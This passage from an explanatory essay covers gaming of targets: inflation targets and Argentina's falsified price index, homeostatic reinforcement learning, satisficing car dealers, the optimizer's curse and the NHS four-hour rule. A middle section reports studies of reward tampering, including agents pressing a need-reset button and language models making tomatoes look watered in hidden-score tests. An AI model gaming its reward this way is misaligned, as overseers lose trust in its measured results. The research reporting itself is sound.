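Recent reviews kept the 2% target but changed how some central banks intend to respond to misses. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) confirmed a symmetric target and called for "appropriately forceful or persistent" action against large, sustained deviations in either direction. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the bank's 2021 strategy had focused mainly on the risk of inflation getting stuck too low.

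In 2020, after years of inflation below 2%, the Federal Reserve adopted a "makeup" strategy of aiming for inflation moderately above 2% for some time after a period below it. This resembles integral action, because past errors affect present policy, but the strategy made up only for undershoots. Kitco's *Fed's Powell announces policy framework tweaks for changed economic landscape* (2025) reports that Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, announced in August 2025 that the bank had dropped the strategy and returned to flexible inflation targeting. The bank now takes past misses into account only insofar as they affect the future. If inflation runs at 4% for three years and then returns to 2%, prices stay about 6% higher than if inflation had been 2% throughout, and the bank does not try to bring them down.

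Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, opened another review in June 2026 and reaffirmed the 2% goal. One of the review's five task forces was on the bank's approach to inflation. By October, Warsh said, inflation had been above the goal for close to six years. He also announced that one meeting in 2027 and two in 2028 would deal only with strategy. In November, Canada renewed its target of 2%, the centre of a 1 to 3% band, for another five years. Inflation there had reached 3.1% in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (2026), and the Bank of Canada had just raised its interest rate for the first time in more than three years.

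### How governments can game the index

An inflation target does not protect against a false price index. Argentina's government took control of its national statistics office in 2007, and the official figures were unreliable until 2015. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) shows that the government had tried before the takeover to find out which shops the statisticians sampled.

*Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) provides independent evidence from prices collected online between October 2007 and March 2011 from the largest supermarket in each of five countries. In Argentina, average annual inflation between 2007 and 2011 was 8.5% by the official index and 20.1% by the online one. Over four years, prices would rise by 39% at the official rate and more than double at the online rate. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online index was close to the official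 one, so the method itself is unlikely to explain the gap in Argentina.

The government had a financial motive as well as a political one, because lower reported inflation reduced payments on the part of its debt that was linked to the official index. In 2011 it fined private economists who published higher estimates, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund formally censured Argentina over its data. Argentina's case shows how large the error can get. A central bank that held an index with the same 11.6-point bias at 2% would be holding true inflation at 13.6%. The case does not show that targets cause governments to falsify statistics, because Argentina had no formal inflation target during those years.

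Governments can also lower a correctly measured index by holding down the prices they control. Brazil's inflation target for 2013 was 4.5%, with a band from 2.5 to 6.5%. The federal government had cut electricity tariffs, kept the state oil company from passing on its full fuel costs, and asked the cities of São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro to delay increases in bus fares. Regulated prices rose by only 1.5% that year while other prices rose by 7.3%, and overall inflation was 5.9%, inside the band. Lower tariffs also had other purposes, such as helping industry. But much of the increase in regulated prices was only postponed. In 2015 they rose by 18%, and overall inflation reached 10.7%.

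Tax changes can shift inflation from one year to another in the same way. If a government cuts sales tax from 20% to 15% on half of what households buy, and shops pass on the whole cut, the price index falls by about 2%. Measured inflation is then about 2 percentage points lower for twelve months, until the cut drops out of the yearly comparison. A government could time the cut for the year before an election, much as staff judged on a threshold may time their work around it.

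A central bank can ignore such movements if it can identify them. The European Union's statistical office publishes an index that holds tax rates constant, although the office assumes that shops pass on every tax change immediately and in full. Frozen prices are harder to correct for. Statisticians can leave regulated prices out of an index, as in the Brazilian figure of 7.3%, but they cannot observe what the bus fare would have been without the freeze.

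## A learning agent that can reset its own needs

A learning agent may be able to alter its own reading, whereas Argentina's government, in falsifying the price index, altered one that other people relied on. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents artificial needs, rewarded them for relieving those needs, and then added an action that reset all the needs at once.

These agents had to find their own rules by reinforcement learning, whereas engineers write a thermostat's rule in advance. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to more reward. The definition of reward came from a neuroscience theory called homeostatic reinforcement learning.

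### Reward as relief

Homeostasis keeps quantities such as an organism's body temperature and blood glucose within narrow bounds. Older models treat the body like a thermostat, but do not explain how a hungry animal develops a strategy for finding food in an uncertain world. Reinforcement learning explains how an animal could learn such a strategy, but takes the rewards as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined the two by defining reward as movement towards the body's setpoints.

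Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the internal quantities, and h₁*, h₂* their setpoints. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from all of them together:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The constants n and m control how steeply the drive rises with the deviation. The reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

With a single need, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the squared deviation. A unit of food then gives a reward of 5 to an animal 3 units short of its setpoint (9 − 4), 1 to an animal 1 unit short, and −1 to an animal already at its setpoint. The objective is therefore two-sided. Eating at or beyond the setpoint raises the drive and so brings a negative reward, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*.

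In the original model, the agent's needs changed only when it acted, so an agent that reached its setpoint could stop acting permanently. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) adds needs that drift by themselves and shows that the theory's main results still hold in continuous time.

An agent that learns from these rewards can act before an error appears, whereas a simple thermostat responds only afterward. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with a homeostatic reward learned the same anticipatory response.

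### Why the total reward has a ceiling

Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum telescopes. The drive is never negative, so the total reward can't exceed D₀, the drive at the start. An agent can't gain by starving itself and then eating, because the rise in drive subtracts as much reward as the later fall adds.

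Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ times its size, with γ slightly below 1. Collecting terms then gives

discounted total = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T.

The total discounted reward still cannot exceed D₀, because the formula only subtracts from it. In an infinite run, the last term goes to zero, so the formula subtracts only a discounted sum of all the later drives. Maximizing the discounted reward is therefore the same as minimizing the discounted deviation from the setpoints, which is Keramati and Gutkin's equivalence result.

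The result depends on discounting. With γ = 1 the middle term vanishes, and the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends. Take an agent that starts with a drive of 3 and has two steps:

| Behaviour | Drive over time | Rewards | Total | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats at once | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Waits, then eats | 3, 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Starves, then eats | 3, 10, 0 | −7, 10 | 3 | 2.0 |

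Without discounting, the agent has no reason to avoid passing through a drive of 10, even if a drive that high would kill a real animal.

### The case for bounded goals, and Klopf's objection

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that homeostatic goals give an agent less reason to take extreme actions and, arguably, less reason to exploit a flawed measure, because too much of a good thing is bad even by the goal's own measure. Having several needs also helps, because no amount of food makes up for a lack of water. Pihlakas recommends homeostatic goals mainly for things with a natural limit, and diminishing returns for open-ended goals such as business performance, so that each further unit adds less value than the one before.

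*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports that Harry Klopf, an early theorist of reinforcement learning, argued in 1982 that theories built on minimizing deviations from an operating point were too limited to explain intelligence. He argued that a theory of "heterostasis", in which agents maximize something open-ended, could do better. Minimizing a deviation can also be written as a maximization, but it has a known best outcome, a deviation of zero, whereas an agent that maximizes without a limit can always try to improve.

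The equivalence result resolves part of Klopf's objection, since a homeostatic agent does maximize reward and can use the same learning algorithms as any other. Keeping needs at their setpoints can also take a lot of skill if they drift in a difficult environment. But once an agent can do this reliably, its reward gives it no reason to get better at anything else. This is much of what attracts Pihlakas to homeostatic agents, although Klopf saw it as a limitation.

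A bounded goal also gives an agent no reason to protect anything outside that goal. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated an agent that could either eat food or pass it to a partner that had no other source of food. The agent rarely shared when its drive covered only its own energy, even if it could observe that the partner was hungry. It learned to share once Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own.

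### Tests of agents and language models

Pihlakas built a set of small grid worlds to test whether agents can pursue bounded goals. In one of them, more food is always better. In another, the agent loses points whenever its food level is too low or too high. The average scores were:

| Agent | More food is better | Food must stay in range |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| DQN, best version | 19.88 | −90.68 |
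| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |

DQN is a standard algorithm that learns to predict the future reward of each action. After about a million training steps, it matched the hand-written rules at collecting food but was no better than chance at keeping food in range. When the map stayed the same from training to testing, its best score improved, but only to −72.91. The language model GPT-4o-mini had only one trial in each world, so its scores are weaker evidence. The learners didn't find a good policy, although the hand-written rules show that one existed.

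*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map and tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both released in 2024, in a simple text exchange. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to consume. Its internal level also changed at random by between −5 and +3, so consuming about 1 unit a step would hold the level steady on average. Each unit consumed earned 1 point. At every step where the level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points per unit of deviation. Overeating was therefore a very poor strategy, because an extra unit added 1 point once but could subtract 10 points at every step from then on.

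The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted. Some pushed the level far past its target, sometimes by larger and larger amounts, and others fell into repetitive patterns. When a model had two needs to balance, it sometimes neglected one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose liken this behavior to a runaway optimizer, but it lowered the models' reward. They also suggest that the runaway patterns might be a form of self-imitation, in which a model copies its earlier answers from the conversation. They ran only ten episodes per model and identified the patterns partly by reading logs, so the tests don't show which explanation is right.

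In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) trained one agent to finish the video game Pong with whichever target score they requested, within a range. Their method adds a running total of past rewards to what the agent observes, because an agent that sees only the ball and paddles can't tell whether it should win or lose the next point.

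### Three needs and a reset button

Metoyer used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The task reward is 1 minus a deduction for time. The shortest route in DoorKey has a median length of 17 steps, and a solution of that length earns about 0.98. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid.

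The agents also had three needs. Seeing a new view relieved the need to explore, picking up an object relieved the need to grasp, and changing the state of a door relieved the need to open. Each need had a setpoint of 0, started every episode at 0.5 and rose steadily up to a maximum of 1. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75. Because a need could not fall below 0, the agent could not overshoot the setpoint, which made this reward bounded but not two-sided.

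MiniGrid has an action called "done", which does nothing in these tasks. Metoyer changed it to set all three needs to zero. This is tampering, because the needs were meant to encourage exploring, fetching the key and opening the door, and the reset relieves them without any of that. Using it at the start of an episode earns the full 0.75. Later uses only recover the reward lost as the needs grew again.

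Because the rewards form a telescoping sum, an episode that doesn't solve the task earns at most 0.75, however often the agent uses the reset. An agent that uses the reset and then solves the task collects the rewards for both. Across 200 layouts of each task, Metoyer found that the best such route earned at least 1.46 after discounting, at every growth rate used in training with the reset. An exact calculation on a smaller grid, which left out the need to explore, put the gain from tampering at only 0.012 at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one. The best policy on that grid used the reset once or twice and then went to the goal.

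The learning algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which makes small changes to a policy so that it favours actions that turned out better than expected. PPO usually rescales its estimates of how much better or worse than expected each action was, within each batch of experience. This is called advantage normalization, and Metoyer ran DoorKey both with and without it. Each run lasted 2 million steps and counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes at the end of training.

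| Task and growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey overall, the agents solved 71 of 80 runs without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. With normalization on, agents that had only the task reward solved 11 of 20 runs. At the slower growth rate, adding needs raised that to 20 of 20, but letting the agents reset those needs lowered it to 1 of 20, worse than with the task reward alone.

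### What the agents did instead

The agents with a reset stayed close to random in their behavior and did not press the reset compulsively. They pressed it on 6–27% of steps, depending on the setting, while an agent choosing uniformly among the seven actions would press it on 14%. They picked up the key in 73–92% of DoorKey episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%, and most episodes ran almost to the time limit.

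This was enough to keep the agents' needs low. When Metoyer replayed the final DoorKey policies, the agents collected 93–96% of the available relief. Their total reward was about 0.7, less than half of what they would have earned by solving the task.

Metoyer proposes an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, so it already collects most of the relief before it has learned anything. The frequent small rewards then mostly teach it when to press, while the rarer goal reward has little influence on each update. The training logs fit this account. Nearly every run reached the goal by chance early, typically within about 27,000 steps, but only 7 of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed had first learned to reach it with any reliability.

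Charging for the reset brought the task back. In DoorKey, with the slower growth rate and normalization on, the results were:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.01 per press, the typical agent pressed the reset 27 times an episode, for a total penalty of 0.27, well below the 0.75 of relief available. At 0.1 per press, the same number of presses would bring a penalty of 2.7. Even with this larger penalty, agents learned more slowly than they did with no reset available.

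### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments. From the second round on, the project's records also include a digital fingerprint of the predictions file, which lets readers check that the file wasn't changed later, although the recording times come from Metoyer. Nine of 23 hypotheses failed.

Metoyer's prediction that agents would keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1 and solve only about 3 of 20 runs was too pessimistic, as they solved all 20.

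Several others concerned "farming", a different exploit, in which an agent without a reset drops the key and picks it up again to relieve the need to grasp. In DoorKey with normalization on, no run farmed when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. Metoyer predicted that farming would also appear in KeyCorridor, in 12 of 20 runs at the fastest growth rate. None of them were farming by the end of training, though many had farmed earlier. Metoyer also suspected that agents farmed because they discovered farming before the goal. If so, starting them near the goal early in training should have prevented it, but 10 of 20 farmed with this head start and 9 of 20 without it.

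Farming also lost reward, because the agents kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum. In the setting where needs grew fastest, the agents' reward from their needs was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. Turning normalization off eliminated farming in DoorKey, but agents with only the task reward then solved the task in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 with normalization on.

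These results come from two tiny worlds and one algorithm with nearly fixed settings. Metoyer did not vary the setting that controls how strongly PPO favours random behaviour, which could matter a great deal because the failed policies are almost random. The check that solving the task earns more reward came after the experiments and assumed an agent that can see the whole grid. Because of a programming error, the agents also got no credit for door changes in the first training episode of each of the 16 parallel copies of the world.

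### The best policy and the learned policy

An objective can fail because its best policy is bad or because training settles on a different policy. The telescoping bound concerns only the best policy. It shows that tampering can't earn more than 0.75, and calculations on the actual layouts show that an agent would lose reward by abandoning the task. Agents trained with PPO still abandoned the task, and nearly every run failed in this way, whereas Maier and colleagues' point that training rarely satisfies an objective exactly might suggest small, scattered errors.

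In most other tests of tampering, the exploit scores well on the reward the agent was given. Metoyer cites a 2026 test by Hilda Osei in which a DQN agent manipulated a sensor to get almost the maximum reward and never achieved the real objective. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gave language models text versions of older safety tests. In one about watering tomatoes, the agent can score by making the tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden measure of real watering, which had a maximum of about 15.

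Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the rewards in some of these worlds. Training raised the visible reward, but the hidden score stayed the same or fell. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and settled on it before they discovered a safer one. Larger models, different prompts and a bonus for varied behaviour did not change this. As in Metoyer's result, early, easy reward determined what the agents learned, although in at least one of these worlds the exploit also earned more than the safe policy.

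If the exploit is the best policy, the designer has to change the objective, because a better learner will find the exploit more reliably. If a better policy exists but the learner gets stuck on the exploit, a learner that explores more effectively might escape it, though Metoyer did not test one. Such an agent would probably still press the reset once or twice before walking to the goal.

A penalty for tampering could help in either case, but the designer has to know which action to penalize. In MiniGrid, tampering was one labelled action out of seven, and Metoyer could just as well have removed it.

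## Car dealers who price to sell at an acceptable level

A used-car dealer rarely finds out the highest price a car could have sold for. Most dealers therefore set a price they would be happy with, wait for a buyer, and lower the price if nobody comes. This price is an aspiration level, and the objective is capped because the dealer stops looking once someone agrees to pay it. The economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people make many decisions this way.

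### Simon's house seller

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected to economists' assumption that people know every option, rank every outcome and pick the best. One of his examples is a homeowner who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The owner has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, and so takes the first offer of at least $15,000. Simon called this kind of choice "satisficing" in a 1956 paper.

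An offer of $25,000 is better than one of $16,000, even if both are satisfactory, but Simon pointed out that the owner may never have both at the same time. A yes-or-no standard may also be a good enough approximation if extra money matters much less above a certain level, and it saves a great deal of work. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a move that was clearly good enough, he could decide after examining fewer than 100 of them in each of the two positions he tried.

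The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options prove easy to find and falls when they prove hard, so a seller who starts too high will eventually sell. A more persistent seller might instead keep the price and look for more buyers.

The German economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten extended this in 1962 to decision-makers with several goals and no common scale for comparing them. In their theory of aspiration adaptation, a firm might have separate target levels for profit, sales and market share. It raises the most urgent one by a step if it can do better than all of them, and lowers one if it cannot reach them all.

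### How German dealers price used cars

In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) followed the prices of two BMW models on Autoscout, Europe's largest online market for used cars, for 15 months from December 2010. They matched cars on 27 advertised features and traced 16,356 cars listed by 628 dealers from the first day of listing to the last. They also interviewed 55 dealers.

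The rule they found has three settings: a starting price, a waiting time and a price cut. The average dealer started 46% of the way from the cheapest matching car to the most expensive. Those who changed their prices waited about a month and then cut the price by 3.4%. Only about 12% of dealers started at or near the lowest price, and 97% of all price changes were cuts. The dealers fell into these groups:

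| Pricing pattern | Dealers | Share of cars |
|---|---|---|
| Equal waits between cuts, 24 days on average | 320 (51%) | 64% |
| Waits that get shorter (47, 40, then 37 days) | 171 (27%) | 31% |
| One price, never changed | 117 (19%) | 3% |
| No clear pattern | 20 (3%) | 2% |

Artinger and Gigerenzer conclude that 97% of dealers use an aspiration level. This includes 117 dealers who never changed a price, which is also consistent with many other rules. Without them the share is 78% of dealers, but that 78% offered 95% of the cars.

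The rule explains why a dealer sometimes offers identical cars at different prices. If the cars arrive a month apart, the dealer may already have cut the price of the first when the second arrives. For 14% of the cars, the same dealer was offering a matching car at a different price on the same day.

Dealers also seem to adapt the rule to local conditions. Waiting times were about 3% shorter for each additional competitor in the region, perhaps because dealers in busy markets find out sooner that a price is too high. But the regional differences the study measured explain only about 3% of the variation in waiting times.

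Artinger and Gigerenzer compared the rule's profits with those of a strategy from a 1980 model by the economist Hal Varian. In that model, some customers compare all prices and others do not, and each seller does best by choosing its price at random from a certain range. Artinger and Gigerenzer estimated an average profit of 18% for the dealers and 7% for Varian's strategy.

This is weak evidence that satisficing beats optimizing. The study had no data on sale prices, so it used the last listed price, and it took costs from industry estimates. The published formula for Varian's strategy also divides a fixed number of customers among the sellers of matching cars, so in a group of five each seller averages a fifth of a sale. The estimate for the dealers counts every car as sold, and this difference alone could explain much of the gap. Varian also designed the model to explain why prices differ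 across a market. A better test would compare the dealers with software that adjusts prices to demand, which the study leaves to future research.

Buyers can exploit the dealers' rule. A buyer who knows that the next price cut is a few days away could save about €800 on a typical BMW 320 by waiting, at the risk that someone else buys the car first.

### The reservation price

Many economists would reply that the house seller may be optimizing after all. If each further offer costs time or money, the best strategy is to accept the first offer above a fixed level, called the reservation price. The best reservation price R makes the cost c of waiting for one more offer equal to the average gain from it:

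c = E[max(x − R, 0)], where x is the next offer.

If offers are spread evenly between $10,000 and $20,000, the average gain over a reservation price R from one more offer is (20,000 − R)²/20,000. If another offer costs $1,250 in time and upkeep, the best reservation price is $15,000. If it costs $200, the best reservation price is $18,000.

An optimizer may also lower the price over time, so a falling price alone doesn't show that a car dealer is satisficing. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance prices for a seller with a deadline. Each day's price should equal the average amount the seller can expect from refusing that day's offer and choosing optimally afterward. With the same range of offers, no waiting costs and three offers to come, the seller should demand $16,250 from the first buyer and $15,000 from the second, and accept anything from the third.

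Simon answered that this calculation requires "virtually complete information" about future offers, which sellers do not have. Suppose a seller expects offers between $10,000 and $20,000, but they range from $6,000 to $16,000. If waiting for each offer costs $1,250, the best reservation price is now $11,000, and it leaves the seller with an average of $11,000 after waiting costs. A seller who holds out for $15,000 waits, on average, for ten offers and nets $3,000. Someone who starts high and lowers the price after a few poor offers avoids much of this loss without calculating any probabilities.

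An optimizer could also learn from poor offers, but it would need to start with a probability for each possible range of offers. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than 60 years of research and concludes that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the probabilities are known, but can do very well when they are not.

### The optimizer's curse

A dealer's score is close to the true value because the price is the money the dealer receives. A company that chooses among projects by forecast profit has to rely on estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased.

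Suppose all the options are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by these amounts on average:

| Number of options | Average error of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The error keeps growing as options are added, slowly but without limit.

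*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof for the general case. It compares the option with the highest estimate to the option that is truly best. The first option's estimate is at least as high as the second's and its true value is no higher, so its estimate minus its true value is at least as large. The estimate of the truly best option is right on average, so the highest estimate must be right or too high on average.

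The error is smaller when the options' true values differ. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and is too high by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced to a mistake in the simulation. Errors that all the options share, such as an overestimate of the oil in a field, also do less harm, because they hardly change the ranking.

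Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is an overoptimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad decision, as with regressional failure in general.

### Stopping at the first acceptable estimate

Now suppose the company examines projects one at a time and takes the first whose estimate is above a threshold t. If all the projects are again worth 0, the average error is the average of a standard normal variable given that it exceeds t:

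average error = φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t))

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at t, and 1 − Φ(t) is the chance that an estimate exceeds t. For a threshold of 1, this gives 0.242/0.159, or 1.53. The error is the same whether there are a hundred projects or a million, because the company stops after about six on average. With only ten projects, there is an 18% chance that none passes, in which case the company must lower its threshold or go without.

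The protection comes from looking at few options. A company that simply took the best of six projects would have an even smaller average error:

| Threshold | Options examined on average | Error of the first acceptable option | Error of the best of that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.53 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 44 | 2.37 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 741 | 3.28 | 3.15 |

A very high threshold removes the advantage. With a threshold of 3, the company examines hundreds of projects and ends up with a larger error than if it had taken the best of 100. The advantage also disappears if the company picks the best of all the acceptable projects. With 100 projects, at least one almost always passes a threshold of 1, so the best acceptable project is the best of 100, and the error is 2.51 again.

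Stopping at the first acceptable estimate reduces the error but can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the projects' true values vary as much as the errors do, both with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 estimates then averages 3.55, and the project behind it is worth 1.77 on average. The first estimate above 1 averages 1.83, and its project is worth 0.92. Stopping early therefore roughly halves both the disappointment and the value. If evaluating projects costs little, the company should choose the project with the highest estimate and halve that estimate before relying on it. Smith and Winkler recommend a general version of this correction, which combines each estimate with what the company expected beforehand. Ben-Haim objects that the company may not know the probabilities the correction requires.

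Stopping early does improve the true outcome when a few options have very large errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, one was an exploit that scored 100, and the rest scored between 0 and 10. An agent that draws actions at random and takes the best gets the exploit about 10% of the time with 100 draws and 63% of the time with 1,000. An agent that takes the first action scoring at least 8 gets the exploit 0.5% of the time, however many more draws it could make. But if it requires a score above 10, it always ends up with the exploit, because no ordinary action scores that high.

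The 0.5% also depends on the actions arriving in random order. If someone who profits from the exploit can present it first, the agent accepts it immediately. That person also needs to fake a score of only 8, whereas fooling a maximizer requires a score higher than that of every other action.

### Planning for a wrong model

A decision-maker can also use a target to choose the plan that can best withstand errors. Ben-Haim does this by asking how wrong the estimates could be before a plan falls short of what it must achieve. For a single option the answer is

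robustness = (estimate − requirement) / size of a typical error.

Suppose project A has an estimated value of 10 and a typical error of 4, while project B has an estimated value of 8 and a typical error of 1. A maximizer chooses A. If the company needs at least 7, A has a robustness of 0.75 and B has 1, so B is safer. If it needs 7.5, the figures are 0.63 and 0.5, so A is safer. A more demanding target can therefore make the project with the less reliable estimate the safer choice.

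Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, developed a related method for planning from data. The data suggest a probability distribution, for example for next year's demand, but the true distribution may differ. The planner sets an acceptable average cost τ, usually a little above the lowest cost that seems possible, and chooses the plan with the smallest k for which

average cost under P ≤ τ + k × d(P, P̂), for every possible distribution P.

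Here P̂ is the distribution in the data, and d is the distance between the two distributions. This is usually the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The plan's fragility, k, is the rate at which the cost can rise above the target as the data become less accurate.

Suppose plan A costs 100 if the data are right and up to 10 more for each unit of distance. Plan B costs 106 and up to 3 more per unit. A planner who minimizes cost on the data chooses A. With a target of 110, both plans are acceptable, and a planner who uses robust satisficing chooses B because its fragility is 3 and A's is 10. With a target of 102, only A is acceptable. Like a high threshold, a target close to the best apparent result leads to the same choice as ordinary optimization.

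An older method, distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the worst average cost over all distributions within a chosen distance of the data. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, point out that this distance is hard to relate to anything in the real world. A target, by contrast, is an amount of money. In their experiments, robust satisficing beat ordinary optimization most clearly when data were scarce or conditions had changed, and its results depended less on the choice of target than the older method's did on the choice of distance. Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2021), in *Robust Conic Satisficing*, also found that robust satisficing could significantly improve on standard ways of choosing an investment portfolio.

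*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) gives examples in which robust satisficing selects a plan that worst-case optimization would not select at any assumed level of error.

Robust satisficing protects against errors in the assumed distribution but not errors in the measure of cost. If a supplier hides part of the bill, the formula uses the understated cost under every distribution, so the plan may look robust when it is not. The guarantee is also weak if a small change in conditions can cause a huge loss, because k is then very large.

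### An investor who aims at a distribution

Berrada, Bossaerts and Ugazio (2024), in *Investments and Asset Pricing in a World of Satisficing Agents*, point out that Simon never gave a formal model of satisficing, and they propose one for investors. They borrow model reference adaptive control from engineering, where a controller compares the behaviour of a machine, such as an aircraft, with that of a reference model and adjusts its own settings to reduce the difference. The investor in their theory has a desired distribution of returns and chooses the portfolio whose returns would be least surprising under that distribution.

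An investor who wants returns to match a desired distribution mostly behaves like an optimizer, but may take risks that don't raise the average return. Suppose the desired returns average 4% a year with a standard deviation of 10%. A safe bond pays 4% every year, and a share fund also averages 4% but has a standard deviation of 20%. An investor who dislikes risk would buy only the bond. The distribution-matching investor would put half the money in the share fund, because the bond's returns alone vary too little.

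The same preference could offer some protection against fraud. Bernard Madoff, an American financier who ran a huge Ponzi scheme until 2008, attracted clients by reporting good returns that hardly varied. Such a record appeals to someone who wants high returns with little risk, but it would look wrong to an investor who expects returns to vary by 10 points a year. However, a fraudster who knew the investor's desired distribution could invent returns that matched it.

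## Hospitals told to treat patients within four hours

The British government sets an aspiration level for England's hospitals, whereas car dealers choose their own. An emergency department is supposed to admit, discharge or transfer at least 95% of its patients within four hours of arrival. Hospitals have gamed this target in several documented ways, but the most detailed study of its effects found that it saved lives.

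### The standard and its level in 2026

The target covered 98% of patients when it took effect in 2004, and the government lowered it to 95% in 2010. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the early regime as "targets and terror". Each organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) received a public rating of up to three stars, and managers with poor scores risked dismissal. Hospitals later faced fines. According to *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019), a hospital that missed 95% in any week of 2011/12 paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed more than four hours, compared with the $140 it earned from the average patient.

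The NHS last met the standard nationally in 2013–14. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E*, published in September 2026, reports that performance fell to a low of 70.8% in 2022–23 and was 74.9% in 2025–26. The 95% standard remains in the NHS Constitution, but since 2023 NHS England, which runs the service, has set lower interim targets. Its *Medium Term Planning Framework* requires every trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) to reach 82% by March 2027 and sets a national average target of 85% for 2028–29.

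In March 2026, 77.1% of patients left within four hours of arriving, just short of the month's 78% target, according to NHS Providers (2026). The national figure includes walk-in centres and minor injury units, where most patients need only simple treatment. In the larger and specialist departments, the share was 64.7%. That September, NHS England reported in *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) that a record number of patients had been seen within four hours. Because the summer was also the busiest ever, the share seen within four hours may not have been a record.

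### A cliff at four hours

A hospital's score is the number of patients who leave within four hours. Staff can therefore raise the score by hurrying a patient who has been there for 3 hours 55 minutes. Once a patient has been there for five hours, the score is the same whether the visit lasts six hours or sixteen. A medical student quoted by Gruber and colleagues described a whiteboard on which a patient's name lit up "like a Christmas tree" after three hours.

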